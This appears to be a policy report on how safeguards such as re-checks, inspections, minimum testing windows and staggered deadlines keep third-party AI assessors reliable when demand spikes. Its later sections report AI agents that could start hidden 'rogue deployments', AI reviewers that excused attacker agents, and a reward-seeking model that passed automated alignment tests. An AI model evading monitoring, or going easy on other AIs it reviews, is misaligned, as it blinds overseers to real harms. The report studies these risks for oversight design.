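|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the re-checks |

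Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all pollution readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations under the new ones. So the improvement came from firms reporting more honestly when they had a reason to, rather than from better firms joining the trial or existing firms learning how to measure pollution.

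The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories had a large influence on this figure, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or power of about one factory in ten.

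Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, and their sample was too small to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whose work was not re-checked could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fees would not have covered the cost of the samples.

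Accuracy pay started a year later and may have had its own effect. When it began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new rules, with no similar rise under the old rules. This evidence is weaker than the main result because every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time.

The trial did not test a deadline rush, because auditors spread their visits over three seasons and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. Pollution audits are also easier to re-check than AI assessments, because a second team can sample the same pipe. In AI, even one evaluator can get very different results from the same runs depending on how it counts cheating, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

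### How a rush affects each safeguard

Most safeguards mainly affect either the chance that an assessor finds a problem or the chance that it reports one. Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's during a demand spike, so the last column is a forecast:

| Safeguard | What it mainly improves | Likely effect of a demand spike |
|---|---|---|
| Entry tests | Finding | Assessors wait for approval, or the approving body cuts corners |
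| Registration without a test | Neither directly, but it makes removal possible | Little, unless everyone has to register at once |
| Bans on assessing one's own advice | Reporting | The ban still works but leaves fewer eligible assessors |
| Assignment and pooled fees | Reporting | They can spread the work, if there are enough assessors |
| Re-checks of a sample | Both | They still work if they can wait until after the deadline |
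| Inspection of assessors | Both | It comes too late for the first rush but can improve the next |
| Disclosure of hours, access and limits | Neither directly, but readers can see when work was thin | Little, since it takes almost no time |
| Penalties | Both, if somebody detects bad work | Regulators may hesitate to remove scarce assessors |

### Entry tests and registers

An entry test can keep out people who don't know how to do the work, but it can't do much about client capture. In Gujarat, certified auditors with relevant degrees filed false reports for years. A test also takes time to run, and the body running it can be rushed too. The Pentagon's accreditation body authorised some cybersecurity assessors without verifying their certificates.

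Gujarat's limit of 15 factories per team protects more directly against a rush. If an AI assessor could take only a fixed number of clients per qualified team, it couldn't spread the same hours over twice as many clients. Clients would have to wait, but outsiders would at least see the shortage. The limit failed in Gujarat because auditors could stay within it and still invent their readings.

American lawmakers are mostly still building their entry rules for AI assessors:

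| Measure | What it does | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state designates expert AI auditors, but nobody has to hire one | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before they audit controls needed for compliance with state law | Signed 9 September 2026; registration required from 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies whether to create a framework | In force since 1 July 2026; report due by 1 November 2026 |
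| Great American AI Act | A federal centre would license auditors for frontier developers | Discussion draft, released June 2026 |

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the California laws as a pair. SB 813 creates the title of "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit their qualifications, proposed methods and evidence for both. The law therefore sets an entry test for the title, but auditors can work without it.

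AB 1405 creates a register of auditors but does not require them to pass an exam. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must provide its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedure. The state must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, though some customers will probably treat it as one.

Both laws will come too late for the first Illinois audits. Developers there must start retaining auditors on 1 January 2028, the same day that California's criteria are due, so no auditor is likely to hold the California title by then. The California register may also cause a small rush, because the state must start issuing registration numbers on 1 January 2029, the same day that the ban on unregistered auditors starts. Unless the agency accepts and processes applications early, auditors could be unable to work legally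 for the first few days or weeks.

Some AI evaluators may not have to register under AB 1405, because it applies to audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, for example, doesn't clearly fit that description.

Virginia's bill would originally have let organisations apply to a state agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators reduced it to a study of the "feasibility and impact" of such a framework, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The act does not commit Virginia to passing one.

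### Who chooses, who pays and who else they work for

The most common independence rule is a ban on mixing advice with assessment, and California adopted one in AB 1405. An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client. It also may not staff an audit with anyone who had material responsibility for its subject while working for the client in the previous 12 months. Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client until the audit is over.

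An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. Without that rule, a tester can start job talks with the developer days after finishing an audit. Frontier developers compete for the same few experts, so the prospect of a job could easily influence what a tester writes. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions.

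These bans take no extra time during a rush, but they can shrink an already small market. Suppose three teams can audit a frontier developer. If one helped design the developer's monitoring system, and another's only biosecurity expert worked for the developer until eight months ago, only one team may be eligible. A regulator with a deadline to enforce would be tempted to waive the bans.

Assigning assessors to clients goes further than banning certain conflicts of interest, because a client can no longer reward a lenient assessor with more work. Rotation alone doesn't remove that incentive. Auditors in Gujarat had to leave a factory after three years, but a reputation for leniency could still win them work at other factories.

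Both California laws let the client choose its assessor. Under SB 813, a designated organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favour the client, but a client that dislikes the report can still hire someone else next year.

Pooled fees have some support in the industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. It also wanted evaluators to be free to publish almost anything except confidential information, which would help protect them from the approval clauses that now let developers block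 a report.

In a rush, a central body that assigns assessors could also see every request, which no single client can, and give each assessor only as much work as its staff could handle. The Gujarat researchers allocated factories in proportion to each firm's number of certified teams. A central body for AI assessment could assign dates as well, so that 210 clients didn't all ask for the same three months.

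It could not increase the number of assessors, though. In the trial's first year, some auditors couldn't take part because their schedules were already full. A flat fee could make this worse during a rush, since assessors would prefer clients outside the pool who would pay more. To prevent this, the pool would have to cover the whole market or raise its fee.

### Re-checks after the deadline

Re-checks can be useful even when they cover a small share of reports. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, an assessor that fakes five reports has a 67% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8⁵). But if re-checkers can handle only 20 reports a month and assessors' output jumps from 100 reports a month to 300, the rate falls to one in 15 and that chance falls to 29%.

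The simplest solution is to do some of the re-checks later. Pollution changes from day to day, so the engineering colleges had to return soon after the auditor, typically within ten days. A developer can keep a model checkpoint for much longer, so a second team could test it two months after the deadline, when assessors are less busy. The original assessor would be told about this in advance. That would give assessors a reason not to write a bad report, though the re-check would come too late to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public if they wrote one anyway.

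A second team can repeat the tests only if the developer keeps the version that was assessed and lets the team use it. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, but doesn't require developers to keep the model. Without the model, the second team could only review the auditor's documents, which is still useful.

Gujarat's bonus for auditors whose readings matched the re-check would be harder to copy in AI assessment. Two honest evaluators may get different results because one built a better scaffold, and a bonus for matching would penalize the one who found more. A bonus for confirmed problems might work better, though it could encourage assessors to exaggerate small ones.

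### Inspecting the assessors

An inspection examines how an assessor works, rather than repeating part of one assessment as a re-check does. The best-known such inspector is the PCAOB, which has examined the auditors of US listed companies since 2003. In its early inspections, it found weak walkthroughs and untested controls in the first Sarbanes-Oxley audits.

Inspections also seem to have pushed weak firms out. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors, each with fewer than 100 clients registered with the SEC, left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided their profession's peer reviews or broken PCAOB rules, and they got worse reports when reviewed.

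Their former clients then moved to stricter auditors, which were more likely to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections improved quality by giving bad auditors a reason to leave.

The case is good but incomplete. A firm that already planned to leave had little reason to follow the new rules, so the decision to leave may have caused some of the rule-breaking. A new auditor may also be more cautious with an unfamiliar client, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed much else about auditing at the same time.

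Stricter rules also led some small audit firms to leave the market shortly before demand rose. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, date the exits to between 2002 and 2004, and the first internal-control audits began in November 2004. The exits probably did limited harm, because small firms tended to audit small companies, which had later deadlines. But in frontier AI, losing even a weak assessment team would be serious, because so few teams can do the work.

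Frequent inspection may work better. The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year or every three years, depending on how many public clients they have. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* finds that, among clients of small and midsize firms, those whose auditors were inspected annually had higher-quality audits but also paid higher fees. Firms inspected every year have more clients, and the extra experience may explain part of the difference.

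A three-year inspection cycle would be much too slow for assessors who enter just before a deadline. A firm that set up in early 2028 for the EU's August deadline might close before anyone inspected it. An inspector of AI assessors would do better to visit new firms first, ideally during their first few engagements, even if that delayed visits to established firms.

Audit firms may not lose many clients after bad inspection results. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites earlier research that found little evidence of American companies changing auditor after a critical inspection report. It also explains that firms might resist improving because better work costs more and leads to more adverse opinions, both of which make the client more likely to dismiss the auditor. Inspectors and clients can therefore push an auditor in opposite directions, which is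 another argument for combining inspections with some limit on the client's freedom to choose its auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to set standards for frontier AI audits and revoke accreditation from bad firms. The government would have final approval of the standards. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are asking for oversight of their own field. They would also benefit if it kept out careless competitors.

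California has nothing this strong yet. Under AB 1405, the state may investigate when it receives a complaint, but the law requires no routine inspections. A client that wanted a lenient report and got one is unlikely to complain. The most useful complaints will probably come from the auditor's staff, and the law protects employees who report violations.

### Disclosure and penalties

An honest statement of what the assessor did is the easiest safeguard to keep during a rush. AB 1405 requires an auditor to describe anything within the agreed scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. An auditor that skipped the hardest tests to meet a deadline would legally have to disclose that.

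But the auditor gives this report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The bill also doesn't require the auditor to state its hours. A published line such as "57 hours, compared with our usual 100" would help readers judge the report more than most of its other pages would. Firms could lie about their hours, as BF Borgers did about its meetings, but a false figure would at least give investigators something specific to check.

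Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels would give readers a simpler label. They describe how much an auditor saw for itself and how much it took from the company:

| Level | What the auditor can support |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly conclusions about particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risk across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements |
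| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Much stronger conclusions; at AAL-4, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general start at AAL-1, and that the companies with the most advanced models aim for AAL-2 soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The labels could help in a rush, because an auditor short of time could assess at a lower level and still publish an honest result. They could do harm if a contract or law required AAL-2 by a certain date, since auditors would have a reason to interpret the definition too loosely.

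Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on change. A developer that rushed an audit before a launch couldn't keep using it after replacing the model. This would reduce the value of a hurried report, though it would create more work for assessors.

Penalties depend on these rules, because a regulator can't punish bad work that nobody detects. Gujarat's regulator could already decertify dishonest auditors, but it considered the audits so unreliable that it barely read them. SB 813 requires the state to plan for suspending or terminating an organisation's title, and to consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity when it does. Under AB 1405, the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General.

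Before removing an auditor, the state must give it notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. This is fair to the auditor, but in a rush the auditor could keep selling assessments until after the deadline. A regulator could reduce the damage by suspending new engagements during the dispute and letting the auditor finish existing ones under supervision, so that dozens of clients aren't left without an auditor.

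### Cost, competition and whether the rules come too early

The full Gujarat package nearly doubled the price of an audit, but the new fee was still only about $900, a small amount for a factory. A second evaluation of a frontier model needs rare experts and a lot of computing power, so re-checking even one in five could be expensive. Disclosure and the ban on assessing one's own advice are the cheapest safeguards, but judging by the Gujarat evidence, rules don't do enough unless somebody checks the work.

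AB 1405 also lets the state charge registered auditors annual fees to recover its reasonable costs. A flat fee would matter little to a large accounting firm but might be noticeable for a non-profit with a few dozen staff. The state could avoid this by basing the fee on revenue.

Accountants have another advantage under AB 1405. A licensed firm that follows its profession's standards automatically satisfies the rules on independence, and largely satisfies those on reports. If the state finds that a firm has broken the law, it refers the case to the accountancy board. This avoids duplicate rules for a profession that already has strict ones. But the profession's rules don't test whether a firm understands AI, while a new group of skilled model testers has to build its compliance system from nothing. If accountants take most of the market for this reason, AB 1405 will have favoured knowledge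 of audit procedure over knowledge of how models fail.

The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows what a good AI assessor should do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California laws because national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Its members would also have to pay for audits. But supporters of outside assessment see the same difficulty. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

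If a state approved today's test methods, it could lock in tests that newer models will soon make obsolete. Approving an assessor's conduct is safer, because rules against assessing one's own work, inventing results or hiding what was skipped don't depend on a settled science of evaluation. California's SB 813 mostly follows this approach. It leaves applicants to propose their own methods and requires the state to review its criteria regularly. The working groups that advise on those criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies. This will bring in expertise, but it will also let assessors' future clients help decide who may audit them.

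OpenAI supported both laws, so not all big developers see such rules as a threat. Big developers can also afford to comply more easily than small companies can.

Stricter rules could also add to the demand that causes the rush. The Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed auditor twice a year. In the earlier example, three teams could complete 12 audits a year, so six developers with two audits each would use all of that capacity, even if each audit were requested for a different month.

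Government testing avoids several of these problems, because a public institute doesn't need fees and can't lose its income by publishing unfavorable results. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise, staff and speed. The UK institute has shown that a government can hire good testers, but public officials also make more mistakes when rushed, as the drug and patent examiners did.

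A government institute with too few people to test every model could still check private assessors as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, by repeating part of a random fifth of their assessments. Assessors would know that someone competent might check their work, and the institute could do most of its re-checks after the rush. It would need a legal right of access to the models, because a developer can currently refuse, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1.

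## Changing the timetable: minimum testing time, staged dates and postponement

Re-checks deal with poor assessments after a rush has caused them. Lawmakers and developers can also reduce the rush by guaranteeing more time for each assessment or by moving the deadlines.

### How firm the 20-day minimum is

The usual figure for a minimum testing window is 20 business days, or four weeks. It appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most capable models. Developers that sign the code promise evaluators enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" only as an example of what is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation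 methods".

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, is worded more narrowly. As miclchen quotes it, 20 business days or more are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", so a small update to an existing model might need less.

Neither document makes 20 days compulsory. The code is voluntary, and a signatory that allows only five days has not automatically broken its promise, though it should be able to explain why five were enough. In their work on evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues overstate the code's text when they describe it as requiring 20 days for most evaluations.

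AEF-1 applies only to organisations that adopt it, and adopting it doesn't let an evaluator decide how long a developer gives it access. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and follows it, but miclchen lists only eight days for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5. SecureBio controls what it discloses, and it promises to publish its access window and explain how any shortage of time or access affected its judgement.

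The code also has an exception that developers are most likely to need during a rush. A signatory normally has to use qualified outside evaluators as well as its own staff. If it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone suitable, it may go ahead without them. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A missing evaluation is easier to notice than a superficial one, but the public still gets a model that no outsider has tested. A developer that wants to avoid this would need to start looking for evaluators about eight weeks before launch, which leaves four weeks for the search and four for testing.

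Those four weeks of testing would make an evaluator much more likely to find some problems. At 100 runs a day, an evaluator could complete 2,000 runs in 20 working days, which gives a 98% chance of seeing misbehaviour that occurs once in 500 runs. With three days of testing, the chance is 45%. If the misbehaviour occurs once in 5,000 runs, however, the chance is only 33% even after 20 days.

Longer testing windows also take up more of the available evaluators' time. The code's drafters assumed that its rules for the most capable models would cover between five and 15 companies. Suppose each company releases three models a year that need full testing, and a separate specialist team spends 20 days on each of the code's four specified risks: chemical, biological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Five companies would keep about five teams busy all year,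 and 15 companies about 14. These figures assume evenly spaced launches. If several companies release models in the same month, they will need far more teams that month.

A minimum testing window protects against an impatient developer but not against an overbooked assessor, which might accept a 20-day window and work on the model for only five of those days. To cover both, a rule would also need to set a minimum number of working hours, or at least make assessors publish the hours they worked.

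A single minimum could also be too long for a minor update and too short for a study in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) prefers "fit-for-purpose" assessments, which gives its members flexibility but also lets a developer in a hurry decide that a short test is enough. The code is more precise about minor updates. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks than an existing model that counts as safe, and there is no other reason to think the new one is riskier.

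### Spreading the due dates

Spreading out the same number of assessments can raise their quality without any new assessors. In the earlier example, 20 firms can do 40 full assessments a month, and 300 clients need one within a year. If 25 clients order each month, every one of them can have a full assessment on time. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that 30% of clients have a serious problem, and that a full assessment has a 60% chance of finding it:

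| | Most clients order late | Orders spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a month | 10 for nine months, then 70 | 25 |
| Full assessments possible a month | 40 | 40 |
| Hours for each late client | 57% of the proper time | 100% |
| Serious problems found, out of 90 | 42 | 54 |

If orders were spread evenly, the firms would also have 15 unused places a month. Seven of the 20 firms could close, and the rest could still do 26 assessments a month.

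A regulator could stagger the deadlines by company size, with the largest first. Large companies usually have more staff to prepare, and their AI systems may affect more people. But assessors would then take on the most complicated clients when they have the least practice. Starting with small companies would give assessors easier cases to learn on, though it would leave the largest risks until last.

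Staggering due dates by anniversary is better for a group of similar companies, such as the frontier developers that Illinois will cover. Each company could report in its own month, which would stay the same every year. Illinois has set no date for finishing the first audit, so developers and auditors could agree on this schedule without a change in the law.

The timetable also has to account for renewals. If 300 certificates all expire on the same day three years later, the rush will return then, even if the first round went smoothly. A company that wants to be assessed early therefore shouldn't lose part of its certificate's term by doing so.

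The drawback of staged dates is that some clients must go first. Spreading the dates over the 12 months before the original deadline means the average client has to be ready about half a year sooner, while spreading them over the 12 months after it leaves the average client unassessed for about half a year longer. Clients also have to be ready when their month comes. Under the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme, assessors had openings in March 2026 that many contractors weren't ready to take. Letting clients swap months would help, provided nobody could keep swapping indefinitely.

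Governments can also introduce assessors in stages. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot under which the state may choose up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems against its risk standards. A pilot of that size can expose a bad test method before hundreds of companies depend on it.

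Kalkar and colleagues also argue that lawmakers should set criteria for which systems need an outside assessor. A company might use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the screening justifies the expense of an outside assessment. Fewer compulsory assessments would leave assessors more time for each, though some of the exempted companies may have serious problems.

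### What happened when regulators postponed

Regulators often postpone a date only after a shortage has become obvious. The terms of a postponement can differ a lot:

| Rule | Length of the delay | What companies had to do to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' opinions on small US companies' internal controls | Just over five years, then cancelled | Nothing |
| New EU certificates for existing medical devices | About three and a half years for riskier devices, four and a half for most others | Apply for a certificate and sign an agreement with a notified body |
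| EU rules for high-risk AI | 16 months for listed uses, 12 for products | Nothing |

The United States initially staged the start of section 404 audits by company size. Larger companies went through the difficult first round from November 2004. Auditors of companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors were originally due to report on internal controls for fiscal years ending on or after 15 April 2005. The SEC postponed that date six times, finally to 15 June 2010. In July 2010 Congress permanently exempted these smaller companies from the audits through the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law.

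The later date kept thousands of small clients out of the first rush, when auditors were already overstretched. Auditors then had several years to practise on larger companies, and the audit regulator replaced the standard that had caused much of the unnecessary work. By 2010 a shortage of auditors was probably a much smaller obstacle than the cost of the audits. But the second round of audits never took place, so nobody found out whether the extra time would have made it better than the first.

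Managers of small companies still have to assess their own controls, as they have since fiscal years ending in December 2007. Investors kept that protection but lost the prospect of an outside check. Exempting small companies from the audit may have been reasonable, because much of an audit's cost is fixed and is a greater burden for a small company. A delay can give lawmakers time to discover that a requirement isn't worth its cost.

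Postponement also rewards companies for waiting. Suppose preparing early costs $100,000 and preparing in a last-minute rush costs $150,000. A company that thinks there is a one-in-three chance of cancellation expects to pay two-thirds of $150,000, or $100,000, if it waits. If the chance is higher, waiting is cheaper on average. After the SEC's third or fourth postponement, a sensible finance director might well have put the chance above one in three. A postponement without cancellation gives a weaker reason to wait, because the company still has to pay later.

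The European medical device rules are a closer parallel to the coming AI deadlines, because both depend on notified bodies. After the EU tightened its rules, manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale. Most of the old certificates were due to expire between January and May 2024. In January 2023 the Commission reported that the 36 notified bodies under the new rules had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, by which time more than 20,000 old certificates would have expired.

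In March 2023, lawmakers extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To use the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024, sign an agreement with one by 26 September 2024, and make no significant changes to the device's design or purpose.

The number of notified bodies then rose to about 50 by early 2025. The extension doesn't account for all of that increase, because more than 20 organisations had already applied for designation when the Commission proposed it. But it did give them time to finish the process and take on clients before the old certificates expired.

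Manufacturers also responded to the new application date. By late 2024 applications had more than doubled from 8,120 two years earlier, and certificates were still far behind. Some manufacturers had probably waited as long as they could. Still, a rush of applications does less harm than a rush of assessments, because a notified body can queue applications without shortening any review. It can also see how much work is coming and hire for it. The American delays set no application date, so they gave auditors no similar warning.

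Lawmakers had good reasons to move both the medical-device and AI deadlines, but the new dates may cause trouble for AI assessment. Many of the notified bodies that must replace the old certificates by the end of 2027 or 2028 will also assess AI in medical devices, for which the AI Act's rules start in August 2028. Clients who need new certificates and clients who need AI assessments may therefore want the same reviewers in the same year.

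### The argument over delaying the AI Act

One argument for delaying the AI Act was that assessors would have had no agreed standards to use. A notified body that started in August 2026 would have had to interpret broad legal requirements for itself, and two bodies could have reached different conclusions about the same product. Some companies would have paid for a largely meaningless assessment and then needed another once the standards were ready. The European Union also concluded that delays in the standards and in national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

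Well before that, in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. They had an obvious interest in delay, but the standards were missing.

More than 100 civil society organisations opposed the Commission's plans to loosen the EU's digital rules in November 2025. The strongest argument against the delay is that people screened by software for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. According to the new regulation's preamble, the changes make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". That may be true once the rules apply, but the delay does reduce protection during those 16 months, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

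The delay also gives companies more time to put systems on the market under the exemption for existing designs, so more systems will escape assessment after the rules start. Postponement therefore puts off the assessment of these systems by more than 16 months, at least where companies rarely alter the design.

The EU published the final text nine days before the first of the old dates. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already paid for much of the work, while those that had done nothing got another 16 months. If standards are late again in 2027, many companies will expect another postponement.

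The Commission had proposed linking the dates to readiness. The rules for listed uses would have started six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and the product rules 12 months after, with the current dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers kept only the fixed dates. A readiness trigger deals with the cause of the delay and can end it early, but assessors can't easily hire staff for an unknown date. Fixed dates make hiring easier only if people expect them to hold.

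It is too early to tell whether the AI delay will produce more assessors. Team-NB thought that designation for medical devices might open only in early 2027. If so, much of the extra time will pass before the first new body can start work. A condition like the one for medical devices, such as requiring manufacturers to apply to a notified body by late 2027, would make better use of the remaining time because regulators would learn of a shortage months before the deadline instead of weeks.

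### Assessing developers between launches

The most troublesome deadline at frontier developers is often a launch date that the developer chose. Assessors can avoid it by examining the company on a regular schedule, as METR did in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

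METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. A conclusion like this would be hard to support by testing one model before its release, because it also depends on the company's monitoring and how its staff use agents.

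METR considers periodic assessment much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessing a single model at its public release. It was writing for its supporters about its own project, so some enthusiasm is natural, but the argument is strong. A model can cause harm inside a company months before launch, and evaluators on a regular schedule don't have to meet a launch deadline. The weakness is that the results go out of date quickly. METR published them in May and expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and a developer that releases a very different model in June still needs someone to test it.

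Kalkar and colleagues describe the FRONTIER AI Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress that would require large developers to have a licensed organisation assess them every six months. This would separate assessments from launches, but it would create two new rushes a year if every developer had the same due dates.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment by outsiders who work inside the company, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. It points out that a fixed end date can discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits and the work took six days.

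The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host such evaluators. Continuous work suits permanent staff, who are easier to hire than extra staff for a sudden spike in work. But it also occupies scarce experts all year, and people who spend every day in a client's office may come to see its problems as the client does. Rotating the staff would reduce that risk but lose some of their knowledge of the company.

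Evaluators can also start testing while a model is still being trained. Charnock and colleagues note that tests on intermediate checkpoints can run alongside training instead of delaying the release, and that developers can provide access to them fairly cheaply. The EU code already asks signatories for lighter tests during development, at points they can set by time, computing power or stage of training. If an evaluator needs 20 days of testing and can do 12 on an earlier checkpoint, eight remain for the final version. However, testing several checkpoints takes more work in total, and some results won't apply to the finished model.

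When a launch can't wait, an assessor can publish an interim report that names the version tested, lists the tests there was no time to run and gives a date for the full report. The interim report may become the only one, because the developer has less reason to cooperate once the model is on sale. Putting an expiry date on the interim report would help, since customers could see that the assessment had lapsed.

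### Using AI agents to test faster

AI agents can increase each assessor's capacity by doing some of the testing, and they may be the only way to read every transcript. Semafor reported that the transcripts in METR's OpenAI investigation were about as long as 10,000 novels. At 90,000 words a novel, one person reading 120,000 words a day would need about 30 working years to read them. METR had six days on site, so it used AI agents for much of the analysis.

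Some agents adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating and described their conduct too charitably. One did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious, and a second agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Adding another AI reviewer doesn't help much if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of cases would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but could still miss 20% if they missed the same cases.

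Automated tests of models can fail too. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

These individual failures don't provide an error rate. Automation is safest where software can check the answer, as in a hacking exercise with a hidden flag. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations but not red-teaming or tests of agents. The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the EU.

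People can check an AI reviewer by reading a random sample of the transcripts it passed. If they find no problems in 300 transcripts, they can rule out only problem rates above about 1%. Among 100,000 transcripts, almost 1,000 could still have problems, so people also need to read the cases where a single miss would matter most, such as any run in which the model obtained a password.

Checking the agents' work reduces the time saved. Suppose assessors spend 50 of the 100 hours in a full assessment running tests and reading transcripts. If AI agents save 40 of those hours but people spend ten hours checking their work, the assessment takes 70 hours. The 20 firms in the example could then do 57 assessments a month instead of 40. That would still be fewer than the 70 a month that clients want before the deadline, but more than enough if orders were spread evenly.

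Automation can also make an evaluator more dependent on the developer. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 worth of computing credits that METR's agents used in those six days.
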